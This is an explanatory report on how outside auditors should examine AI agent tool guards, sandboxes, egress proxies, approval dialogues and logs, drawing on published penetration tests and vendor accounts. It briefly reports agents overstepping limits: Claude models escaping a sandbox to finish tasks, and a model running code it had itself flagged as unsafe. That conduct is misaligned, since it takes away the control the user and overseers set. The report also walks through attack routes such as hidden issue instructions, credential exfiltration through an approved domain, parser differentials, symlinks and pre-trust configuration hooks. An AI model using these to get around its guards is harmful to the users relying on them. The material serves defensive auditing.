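# Independent security audits of AI agent guardrail software: what they cover and when self-review is not enough

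## What is agent guardrail software, and what counts as an independent audit?

Agent guardrail software consists of ordinary programs that sit between an AI agent and the computer it works on. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It might read a bug report, edit four files, run the tests and send the change to a colleague. Guardrail software checks, confines or blocks those steps. People who give agents access to their files, networks and accounts rely on this software, but few of them can check it themselves. An independent audit is an examination of the software by competent outsiders who did not build it, do not gain from a good result and report what they find.

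### From a request to its effect

The model inside an agent only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the developer lists the available tools, the model replies with a structured request, or tool call, that names one tool and supplies its arguments, and a separate program carries out the request and sends back the result. This program is the harness, which OpenAI, writing about its coding agent Codex, describes as "the core agent loop and execution logic". The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) likewise explains that OpenAI's models can propose tool calls but cannot execute them. Every action therefore passes through ordinary code, which can block it.

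Suppose a programmer types a harmless request, "run the project's tests". The harness passes this to the model, which returns a shell tool call containing the command that starts the test runner. Nothing has happened on the machine yet.

The call now reaches the tool guard, which inspects each tool call and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the call first goes through any hooks, which are small programs that a user can install to inspect calls. According to Anthropic, a hook can deny the call, but its approval does not override the deny and ask rules that come after it. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) gives the order of the rules: deny, then ask, then allow, with the first match applied. The guard probably finds an allow rule for the test run, or else it asks the programmer. Either way, it decides only whether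 the command may start, based on the command's text. A test suite is itself a program, sometimes a large one, and the command that launches it shows almost nothing about which files the tests will open.

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach, whatever the process tries. Anthropic explains that a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only to the working directory. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) adds that the operating system applies the limits to every script and subprocess the command starts. According to OpenAI, test runners in Codex also inherit the sandbox's boundaries. If a test tries to write to the programmer's home directory, the operating system refuses the write and the test fails. The sandbox checks only whether each attempted access is allowed, not whether running the tests is a good idea.

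Suppose another test downloads sample data. All outgoing traffic must go through the egress proxy, which controls what may leave. Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy running outside it, which checks the requested domain against a list and prompts the user about new domains. OpenAI's hosted version also keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. Xu and colleagues describe a proxy that gives the container placeholders and substitutes the real secrets only when a request leaves for an approved destination.

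The tests finish, the harness collects their output, and the model reads it and proposes the next step.

Few setups have all of these parts switched on. Plaskett, who reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security firm NCC Group, found in May 2026 that by default the command-line version of Claude Code ran without a sandbox, while Cursor's desktop version ran with one. A sandbox typically covers the shell but may not cover the agent's other tools.

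### When the model is wrong

The test output that the model read could contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and then follows as an instruction. Such text could also be in a project's README, an error message from a downloaded library, or a web page. Training models to ignore all instructions in what they read would block useful ones too, such as a tool's documentation, which should change what an agent does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes useful instructions from harmful ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably establish where an instruction came from.

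Training does help against prompt injections. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in one benchmark, these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, a model since superseded, about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The success rate was 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's replies, which is the more relevant figure when an attacker can keep trying.

Models also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox "helpfully" to finish a task. An attacker can also work through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. The model complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so nothing about its source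 was suspicious, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic reliably stop such an attack.

The tool call is a trust boundary, a point where requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, so the builder of a guard has to assume that the model making the call may be mistaken or under someone else's influence. Teaching slides from UT Austin call for "limits that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". Asking a person to approve each step is a different kind of check, but people who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them.

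### Three demands on a security check

Security engineers have had a way to judge this kind of check for over fifty years. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, considered computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write programs. The concern was a malicious user with legitimate access, which is similar to an agent that has taken instructions from a stranger. The report bases its answer on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

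Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. First, every reference has to go through it, a property now known as complete mediation. If the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. Second, the mechanism has to be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. Third, it has to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates "small enough" with being possible to prove correct.

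The Honeywell 635, a machine of the time, shows how these demands affect one another. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover everything. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and Anderson considered the success of several break-in exercises enough to show that it could not protect itself.

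The University of Vermont, in its guidance on Claude Code, points out that an agent can reach a user's files through the built-in file tools or the shell, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. *agent-guard*, an open-source hook, has this gap. It logs every tool call and keeps a fixed list of seven file tools inside folders that the user chooses. The package is under 40 kilobytes compressed, so it does well on size. It fails the requirement for complete mediation because the folder limits do not apply to shell commands, and it fails on tampering because shell commands could also change its settings file. The package's documentation lists both gaps, calls the hook an advisory tripwire, and offers a separate command that runs a program inside a real sandbox.

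Anderson's requirement that a guard be small rules out model-based guards, which rely on a trained classifier or a language model to make decisions and therefore have an error rate. Codex has a model-based guard that OpenAI designed to stop actions such as sending credentials to untrusted destinations. Claude Code also has one, and Anthropic reports that it misses about 17% of overeager actions. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a rule, and that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong. Anthropic accordingly treats its classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

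Anderson's requirements don't cover what should happen when the check itself breaks. A guard can then refuse the action, which is called failing closed, or allow it, which is called failing open. *agent-guard* does both. Its hook allows the tool call after any internal error, so that a bug in the guard can never stop the agent from working, but its sandbox command refuses to run anything if it finds no sandbox on the machine. This split seems defensible, because failing open suits a logger or a secondary check but is a serious flaw in the only barrier between an agent and a user's keys. Claude Code leaves part of this choice to the customer through a setting, off by default, that treats an unavailable sandbox as a hard failure. Anthropic provides it for organisations that depend on the sandbox as a security gate.

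### Kinds of review

Custom code probably needs outside review the most. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used components (the virtual machine software and the system-call filters) held up, and the flaws appeared in what its own engineers had built around them, including an egress proxy. Capable attackers have probed those older components for years, but a new tool guard is nearly all custom code and has had no such scrutiny.

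"We had it reviewed" can mean at least six things. The table orders them by how independent the reviewers are of the builders, from authors who reread their own work to outsiders who review it without being hired.

| Kind of review | Who examines what | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The builders, or the model that wrote the code, go over their own work | The software matches what its builders had in mind, as far as they can tell |
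| Review by colleagues | People in the same team or company read code that they did not write | A second reader followed the code and found nothing to object to |
| Penetration test | A hired team attacks the running software for an agreed time | This team did not get through in this time |
| Independent code audit | Outsiders read the source, test it and compare it with what the builders claim | Competent people examined stated parts of one version, and these are the flaws they found |
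| Attestation of a company's controls | An outside assessor checks whether a company follows its declared procedures, such as who may change the code | The organisation works in the way it describes |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who cares to look, for a reward per valid flaw | Whoever looked found these flaws; a quiet year may mean that nobody looked |

A reviewer's independence does not determine how thorough the review is. A careful self-review may cover every line of code, while an outside assessor can attest to a company's controls without opening a source file. A buyer who asks about the guard's code and receives such an attestation learns something about the company but almost nothing about the guard.

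Penetration tests invite the most over-reading. Anderson was already sceptical of the "tiger teams" of the day, which broke into systems on request. Their results depended heavily on who was on the team, and repairing what a team found gave no assurance that it had found everything. If a team failed to get in, the only honest conclusion was that the state of the system's security was unknown. (This was a somewhat theoretical case in 1972. Every known team had got in.)

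A code audit can reveal more, because auditors see paths through the program that no attack happened to take, but they need a standard to measure the code against. Anderson complained that without a stated model of what "secure" meant, evaluators had no criteria for deciding when a system had reached that goal. The problem persists in audits of coding agents, where Plaskett found it hard to establish which attacks broke a boundary the vendor meant to defend and which used behavior the vendor regarded as working by design. A guard is easier to audit if its documentation states what it does not cover than if the documentation makes a general promise of safety.

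Some marks of quality involve no review. PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, displays a verified provenance record for *agent-guard*. The record confirms which publisher a file came from, but not whether the code is good. PyPI warns on the same page that it does not audit the packages it distributes.

### An example for the rest of the discussion

This report returns to one invented example, an open-source tool guard of 6,000 lines. Before each tool call, the guard compares the call with the user's rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. A coding agent wrote most of the guard over many steps, without a person reading each one, which is what this report means by AI-written code. The same agent wrote most of the tests, and they all pass. The two maintainers, who work on the project in their spare time, have read the parts that seemed important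 and asked the model to check the rest. Nobody outside the project has reviewed any of the code.

At 6,000 lines, the guard is short enough for a competent outsider to read in full, probably within a week or two. So far, all the evidence in its favour comes from the top two rows of the table.

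## What should an audit of a tool guard examine?

An outside auditor of the 6,000-line guard has to check whether the code enforces the users' rules and whether those rules are any good. These questions need different evidence, because the code can enforce a bad rule correctly, or fail to enforce a good one because it parses the commands incorrectly. Most of the work is in checking enforcement, and the simplest way to organise it is to follow one tool call from the moment the model produces it to its entry in the log.

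### Two products tested in 2025

Commercial products need auditing as much as hobby projects do. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agents in 2025. They found that stricter coding standards and formal security reviews had not prevented the weaknesses already familiar from open-source agents.

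One product was an assistant for GitHub that reads a bug report (an "issue"), looks for the faulty code and proposes a fix. A developer starts it by tagging the issue. The testers had the source code and worked on a copy in an isolated environment. They considered two attackers, one who could only open issues and comment on them, and one who could also change a repository's code. The first attacker's access was enough to compromise the assistant. When the error report in an issue contradicted the actual code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a false report could steer the proposed fix. Text in an issue could also make the assistant run commands that its designers had meant to exclude. The testers used this to take control of the assistant's container, which had access to copies of other repositories.

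The other product was a platform on which customers build chatbots from ready-made tools. The testers acted as an ordinary customer. Two of the tools ran Python code on the platform's servers. The language model flagged one piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let customers run their own tools directly, without the model, so any filtering in the model did not apply there.

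When the testers later asked the developers what protection they had put in place, the developers cited user approval, lists of permitted and forbidden command patterns, and the company's existing cloud security. Eykholt and colleagues found all of these too weak. Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are, but both came out of the kind of internal process that tends to reassure buyers.

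### Routes around the guard

An audit should begin by testing complete mediation, the first of Anderson's requirements. According to *Metis* (2026), a gate has to report which paths to an effect it covers. The auditor therefore starts from effects, such as deleting a file or sending data to an outside address, and lists every way the agent could cause each one. The list usually includes the built-in tools, the shell, scripts the agent writes and later runs, plugins, and debugging interfaces like the one on the chatbot platform.

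*AuthorityLens* (2026) applies this approach to a coding agent. It specifies an outcome, such as one file being deleted and everything else left intact, and determines whose approval that outcome requires in each of the agent's approval modes. For direct forced-deletion commands, one mode requires the user's approval, another requires approval from a component named Guardian, and the full-access mode rejects the command. But the study also counts other ways to delete a file, so for deletions inside the workspace it lists only the assistant's approval as necessary in all three modes.

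An auditor should ask for a list of the reachable paths on the running system, with the mechanism that covers each one. *Governed MCP* (2026) shows why a builder's own count needs checking. It describes a gateway in the operating system's kernel through which agents reach their tools. The author first claimed that the gateway covered 100% of 123 paths, but later rebuilt the test to enumerate the reachable paths on a live system. The new test found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43, and the author withdrew the earlier claim.

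The usual repair is to move the check to a lower level that all the routes pass through. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the kernel, and allows or refuses each one before the kernel carries it out. A deletion inside a script then gets the same check as a deletion command, and if the guard refuses it, the rest of the script can continue. If this is too much work, the builder can remove the uncovered tool or document the gap.

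### Reading the command

A guard that checks every command may still allow some it should block. The GitHub assistant's terminal tool permitted only listed commands, which the developers had drawn from those the assistant used in benchmark tests. It also checked permitted commands for banned options and refused to redirect output. Many reviewers would have accepted this design, but it failed because a list of command names doesn't show what each program can do. Some of the permitted utilities can start other programs through lesser-known features, and the developers had banned one such option but missed a similar one.

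Plaskett found the same class of flaw in the coding agents he reviewed, and says that permission bypasses have a long history of reports. In Claude Code, most of them involved a command that the guard treated as read-only or arguments that added a second command. He also describes a subtler problem, the parser differential, in which the guard's parser and the shell divide the same text differently, so the guard approves one command and the machine runs another.

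To test for this, an auditor can run many commands through both the guard's parser and the real shell, on every operating system the guard supports, and check whether both produce the same program and arguments. The auditor should also ask why none of the options for each entry on the permitted list can write a file or start a program. Any entry for which nobody can answer should be removed. According to Plaskett, Anthropic has been regularly pruning its own list of read-only commands and safe options.

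The easiest repair is to refuse any command that the guard cannot fully parse, or to ask the user about it. OpenAI did this in Codex for a form of PowerShell syntax that the guard had modelled incorrectly. A more thorough repair avoids the shell wherever possible, so that the guard passes the operating system the same program name and arguments that it checked. File names need similar care, and Anthropic warns that a guard must resolve links before it validates a path (more on this under sandboxes).

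### Conflicting rules and broken checks

After the guard parses a command, more than one rule may apply to it. In the GitHub assistant, the guard skipped the forbidden list when a command matched the permitted list, so a forbidden command could get through attached to a permitted one. Claude Code prevents this mistake by checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

The order in which rules apply is harder to get right when the rules are set in several places. Eykholt and colleagues also studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as its code stood in February 2026. Its permissions can apply globally, to one agent, to one session or to one tool, and the precedence among them is complex. A user may weaken the protection by accident, and a configuration audit can miss the error because each rule is valid and only the combined result differs from what the user intended.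 An auditor should look for a test of each kind of conflict, with the expected result written down beforehand and matching the documentation. The usual fix is to let a refusal take precedence at every level. It also helps if the guard reports which rule determined the result, so that users can notice their own mistakes.

To see how a guard handles errors, the auditor has to cause some by stopping a process the guard depends on, delaying an answer past the time limit, and damaging the rules file. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, unrelated to the *agent-guard* hook, whose client forwards each tool call to a central server and enforces the answer. This lets an organisation manage many agents under one policy, but it makes every decision depend on a network connection. Luo and colleagues do not say what the client does if the server fails to answer, and I would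 expect any auditor to test that first.

An error message isn't quite enough evidence that a guard blocked a request. The tests in *Governed MCP* use a stronger check, comparing the gateway's behaviour on failure with its internal counts of total and blocked requests. Fixing a guard that lets requests through when it fails often takes only a small code change, so that the decision starts as "refuse" and only a completed check can change it.

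Missing information can make a guard fail open without any error. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns a written policy into rules for a tool guard, uses two kinds of rule. A precondition blocks a call until something is true, for example until the customer has confirmed. A prohibition blocks a call while something is true, for example while the payee is unknown. If the guard lacks the relevant fact, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation or authorisation.

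### Changes after the check

What a guard approved may change before the action takes place, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines this flaw between tool calls, where an agent reads a record, another process changes it, and the agent then acts on what it read. The study tested three defences: rewording the prompt, monitoring the state of the data, and fusing two tools into one. Together they lowered the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% on the study's 66-task benchmark, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The change can also happen within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after a browser agent has chosen what to click but before the click arrives.

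A tool guard has an easier task than an agent because it controls both the check and the handover for execution. The auditor should check that the machine runs what the guard approved. Approving a file name doesn't ensure this if the agent can still edit the file. The builder can have the guard run a copy that the agent cannot access, or record a cryptographic hash of the file at approval and check that it still matches just before the file runs.

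Remembered approvals lengthen the gap between approval and use. *AgentBouncer* stores each decision and reuses it for identical requests during the rest of the run. This seems fairly safe for system calls, because a script that has changed will make different calls. It would be much less safe in a guard that remembered only "this script may run". Remote tools have the same problem over weeks instead of seconds. Anthropic points out that a provider can change what a tool does at any time after the user approves it.

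NOMOS lets each confirmation cover only one attempt. In one recorded run, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate refused the second attempt. Some users would find this annoying, but it prevents the agent from moving further from what the customer agreed to with each retry.

### Who can write the rules?

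The rules may not come from the user, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. Coding agents often read some of their settings from the project folder, and a stranger may have written the project.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them exploited the fact that the program processed input from a folder before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, a developer copies a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file that defines a hook. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a new folder, but it read the project's settings during startup, before it asked. The attacker's hook therefore ran automatically before the user could answer.

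Anthropic made the same kind of fix each time, so Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project, loading settings and any service listening on the local machine like a request from the internet.

Other companies made this mistake as well. Plaskett lists a similar flaw in Cursor's command-line version, and remarks that flaws in one agent often turn up in another because the designs are alike. He also describes a later case in Claude Code on Windows, in which the program looked up a system utility before the trust prompt and could find a copy planted in the repository. This one involved no settings file, so an auditor has to trace everything that happens at startup. A good test uses a folder full of harmless marker files, each of which would leave a trace if the program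 acted on it. The auditor opens the folder, declines to trust it and looks for traces. (In Cursor's desktop version, Plaskett found the trust prompt switched off by default, which leaves nothing to decline.)

The agent may also try to change the rules while it works. All the vendors in Plaskett's review protect their configuration files against this, though he lists several flaws in how they recognised the protected paths. OpenClaw is more exposed because its main session runs without a sandbox by default and can reach the program's own code and settings. The usual remedy is to keep the rules outside the project, somewhere the agent's account has no permission to write. A stricter design would let a project's settings add restrictions but not remove them.

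An auditor of the invented guard would check where its rules file is stored. If the file is in the project folder, the coding agent that the guard supervises can probably edit it.

### The approval dialogue and the log

When the guard asks a person for approval, the person can judge only what the screen shows. The developers of the GitHub assistant held that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting language allows text that does not appear on the finished page, so a developer could tag a bug report that looked harmless while the assistant received hidden instructions from someone else. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. Their conclusion is strong for approval of a whole task in advance, but a user who approves one exact command, fully displayed, has more information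 to judge by.

An auditor should check that the approval dialogue shows fully and accurately what will run. Vendors already recognise mismatches between the two as a class of flaw. In May 2026 Plaskett examined a new Claude Code feature in which the model writes a JavaScript program to carry out its tool calls. The program ran outside the operating system's sandbox, so the approval dialogue was the only boundary, and users could approve the raw script without clicking to view it. The auditor's tests should include long commands, invisible characters and text that imitates the dialogue's layout. Builders can avoid most of these problems by generating the display from the parsed command that the guard will pass on, and by showing important details, such as the destination of a transfer, without an extra click.

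Logging is the last step in a tool call, and people need the log most after something has gone wrong. Anthropic points out that if poisoned text leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log will show a successful, authorised call, whatever the log's format. The products that Eykholt and colleagues tested did not always have a record of what the agent had read and decided, and the company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

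An auditor can at least check that the log matches events by making a series of calls with known results and comparing those results with the log. A log should distinguish attempted calls from refused and completed ones. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated prompt-injection attacks, does not always make this distinction. When Yu and colleagues used it to test their gate, it counted eleven runs of one attack as successful although the gate had blocked every malicious call. For that attack, AgentDojo scored the calls that the agent had issued, whether or not they took effect. Developers can fix a weak log by recording the exact call, the rule that decided it and the outcome, and by storing the record where the agent cannot alter it.

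### Tracing paths through a whole agent

An audit that examines the steps one by one can miss flaws that arise between components. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates the search for these flaws. The tool analyses the agent's source code and draws a graph with components as points and the calls and data passing between them as lines. It then uses public vulnerability databases and a scan by Claude Code to mark components with possible weaknesses, and adds the guardrails that apply on the paths between components, such as input checks and requests for approval.

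An attack now corresponds to a path through the graph, from a place where outside text enters to an operation that could do harm. AgentLens collects such paths and removes duplicates. If time is short, it ranks them by

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length,

with severity and length each scaled so that the highest value is 1. Long paths rank lower because more can go wrong for the attacker along the way. A language model then writes test inputs for each path and sets them in a realistic task of up to five turns, and the tool runs the task on the real agent with its guardrails on. A path counts as a vulnerability only if the run meets a condition for a violation that the researchers had defined beforehand. Security experts reviewed the results by hand.

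A finding in Aider, a coding assistant, shows what the graph contributes. Aider could fetch a web address mentioned in a conversation. One component picked out the address and asked the user for permission, and another fetched the page, but neither checked whether the address pointed to an internal service. Someone reading either component alone could easily assume the other did the check, and the permission request made the process look guarded.

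Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five popular open-source coding agents of 38,000 to 386,000 lines. It produced 70 candidate paths and confirmed 44 of them (about 63%) as vulnerabilities, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have received CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known software flaws. The table compares AgentLens with two earlier tools on two agents, one of which is Langflow, a program for building AI applications.

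| Tool | How it works | Confirmed on Langflow | Confirmed on Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | Graph of paths, then multi-turn runs | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz | Automated attack attempts with single prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | Analysis of the code without running it | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit's result was zero because the things it reported, such as dummy passwords in test files, were harmless when the program ran. A list of suspicious lines takes maintainers time to check, and after enough false alarms they may stop reading it. An audit can avoid this by confirming each finding in a running agent.

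The evaluation doesn't show how many vulnerabilities AgentLens missed, because nobody knows how many the five agents contain, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. As a partial substitute, they tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, and it found 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, found at most two of the flaws when it worked alone. Memory of published flaws therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 15, though the researchers don't rule it out. They also tested mainly coding agents, and other kinds of agents may differ.

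What AgentLens found is also open to some argument. In six of the twelve published cases, an agent acted on instructions or guidance planted in places such as a README, a code comment or a tool's reply, which a vendor might call a general weakness of language models. Other cases are clear enforcement failures, such as a patch function in Roo-Code that could change files outside the workspace. Lv and colleagues expect a maintainer or in-house engineer to run AgentLens, so a clean result from it would usually still be self-review.

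### Is the policy right?

A guard could pass every test described so far and still enforce the wrong rules. In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues measured the limits of automatic policy checks. Their system has a language model propose rules from a company's policy document, checks those rules with ordinary code, and gives the ones that pass to a guard that makes its decisions without a model.

The checks are static, meaning they examine the rules without running an agent. They need only the proposed rule, the tool descriptions and two small tables that a person prepares. The model proposed 79 rules for an airline's customer-service policy, and the checks repaired or rejected 37% of them as unable to work properly. For a retailer, it proposed 53 rules, and the checks repaired or rejected 13%. In one typical defect, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until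 the user had authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication. Another rule required the customer's approval just to look something up. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never function.

Some defects of this kind are dangerous because they produce no error. In the AgentDojo tests, one rule inspected an argument named "recipient", but the email tool's argument was "recipients". The rule never applied, so the guard allowed every email. Comparing the argument names in the rules with those in the tools finds this mismatch immediately, and a builder could run that check on any rules file, whoever wrote it.

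Static checks cannot establish that a rule matches the policy's meaning. The model turned an instruction to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule reversed the instruction but passed every static check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent had done its job successfully. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests.

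Replay catches errors that are nearly total, but it missed smaller ones. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also refused cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy allows. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. On a simulated travel service, one rule was meant to admit only calendar entries that the user had asked for. It checked only whether the user had asked for some change, so one injected entry got in. The model can also leave a policy clause out of the rules entirely. In the retail tests, 21 of the 40 violations that the guard let through fell under two omitted clauses.

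Even with these errors, the guard reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's state-changing calls. The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy's requirement that the customer confirm a change to a booking before the agent makes it. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the unguarded agent's rate drops to 36.8%, and code review cannot determine which reading the airline intended.

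The policy permitted some of the remaining harm. In the banking tests, it allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to an injected instruction by paying someone on that list, and the guard correctly allowed the payment. A stricter policy, tested on a simulated Slack workspace, barred any action on a target that the user had not named. It stopped every attack, but the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% without a guard to 14.3%. Colleagues often ask an assistant to follow up a link that someone else posted, and the rule cannot distinguish such a request from an attack.

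Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves, since the benchmark has none, and revised the banking policy once after seeing it obstruct ordinary tasks. They published every rule the guard enforced but not the guard's code, so an outsider can judge the policies but must trust that the guard enforced them correctly.

An auditor can find these problems by asking for a table that lists each sentence of the policy next to the rule that enforces it, with a blank where no rule does, and by replaying recorded work to see what the rules would have refused. The policy's owner decides whether to accept a gap. Users of the invented guard write their own rules, so they own the policy, and in this part of the audit the auditor can assess only the default rules that the maintainers supply. Many users will probably never change those defaults.

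## What should an audit of a sandbox examine?

The auditor of a sandbox needs to examine only what a program inside it can reach, because a sandbox, unlike a tool guard, does not interpret commands. It is safest to assume the program is hostile. The auditor can write a small test program that tries to access harmless markers, such as a dummy key or a file outside the project, and see which attempts succeed.

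The table lists the boundaries to test, with the repair that usually follows a bad result.

| Boundary | What the auditor checks | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Whether markers outside the allowed folders stay out of reach, even when a link inside points to them | Resolve links first, then check the path |
| Files that other programs read later | Which programs outside the sandbox read what the agent writes, and whether any would run it | Protect those files, or release changes one file at a time |
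| Network | What each permitted service can do, and for whose account | Check the credential and the operation as well as the destination |
| Credentials | Whether dummy keys from the host turn up inside | Keep real keys outside and attach them to approved requests |
| Kernel or hypervisor | Type of isolation, version in use, devices and system calls within reach | Update promptly and remove what the work does not need |
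| Tools outside the sandbox | Every component that runs outside and takes requests from inside | Move it inside, or limit what it will do |
| Requests for more access | Who can grant an exception, and how much it covers | Limit each exception to one action, or allow none |

### Files and links

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop application for office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The only parts of the user's disk inside it are a settings folder and the workspace the user selects. Anthropic offers three modes for a shared folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. An auditor should test each mode separately. In the third mode, for example, the auditor should check whether an agent that cannot delete a file can still empty it.

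A symbolic link is an entry in one folder that points to a file somewhere else. If the sandbox checks the path as written and follows the link afterwards, a link inside the workspace can lead outside it, which is why Anthropic advises resolving links first. Builders can easily get the order wrong without noticing, because both orders give the same result for ordinary files, so a test suite without links will pass either way.

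Many sandboxes restrict writing more than reading. Claude Code's sandbox allows reads, confines writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. A program inside may therefore be able to read a user's keys, and only the network limit stops it from sending them out. When Anthropic introduced this sandbox in 2025, it said that without network limits a compromised agent could send out a user's keys, and that without file limits the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access. An auditor who finds one of the two limits weak should not count the other as much protection.

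### Files that a trusted program reads later

File limits control where an agent can write, but not how other programs use what it wrote. A coding agent must be able to write to the project folder. The user's editor, version-control program and build tools read the same folder, usually from outside the sandbox and with the user's full rights. Some of the files there determine what those tools run. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the firm Pillar Security reported flaws of this kind in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity in July 2026, and patches followed, though Google downgraded the two in its products.

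The auditor needs a list of the programs outside the sandbox that read the project folder. For each program, the builder should be able to identify which project files can make it run code and explain what stops the agent from changing them unnoticed. The builder can write-protect those files or run those programs inside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a third option, in which the agent works in a small virtual machine and its changes reach the user's copy only after a decision on each file. This helps only if whoever decides knows which files are dangerous, and the list of dangerous files changes whenever the user installs a new tool.

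### Data leaving through an approved domain

Cowork's egress proxy compared each outgoing request with a list of approved domains. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, which programs use to access its models, because Cowork cannot work without it.

An outside researcher reported how this could fail. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them through the API's file storage function. The proxy found the destination on its list and let the request through, so the files reached the attacker's Anthropic account without any part of the sandbox malfunctioning.

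Anthropic, which had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain approves every function that a program can reach there. The builders of Cowork had approved a domain so that it could consult the model, but that domain also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. A code-hosting site that a builder approves for downloads could create the same problem, since such sites usually accept uploads too.

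An auditor should list what each service on the sandbox's allowlist can do. The most important functions are those that store data, send messages or fetch other addresses on the caller's behalf. The auditor should also check whether each service would accept a stranger's credentials from inside the sandbox. A list of twenty domains might take a day to check, and some entries will probably be unnecessary.

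Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. Anthropic had to check where requests came from inside the virtual machine because, on its servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

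This proxy runs on the same side of the boundary as the agent's code, so an auditor would want to know whether a program that took full control of the virtual machine could alter or bypass it. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover and that it deliberately kept the other four minimal.

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 announcement that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated" in Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox filters traffic by domain, so this can be true only if an attacker cannot receive data through any approved domain.

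### Credentials

A key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, the user or the model, but the agent must still be able to do work that needs the key. Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, handles this for GitHub with a proxy outside the sandbox. The git program inside the sandbox holds only a limited credential. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the request, such as whether a push goes to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token. Unlike a list of allowed domains, the proxy checks what the agent is doing at the destination.

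Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives each session a token with fewer rights. Revoking that token leaves the user's own access intact. The auditor can plant dummy keys on the host and search for them in the sandbox's files, settings and environment variables. The session token has to be inside the sandbox, so the auditor instead assumes that it has leaked and works out what a stranger could do with it, and for how long.

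### The package mirror in the Hugging Face incident

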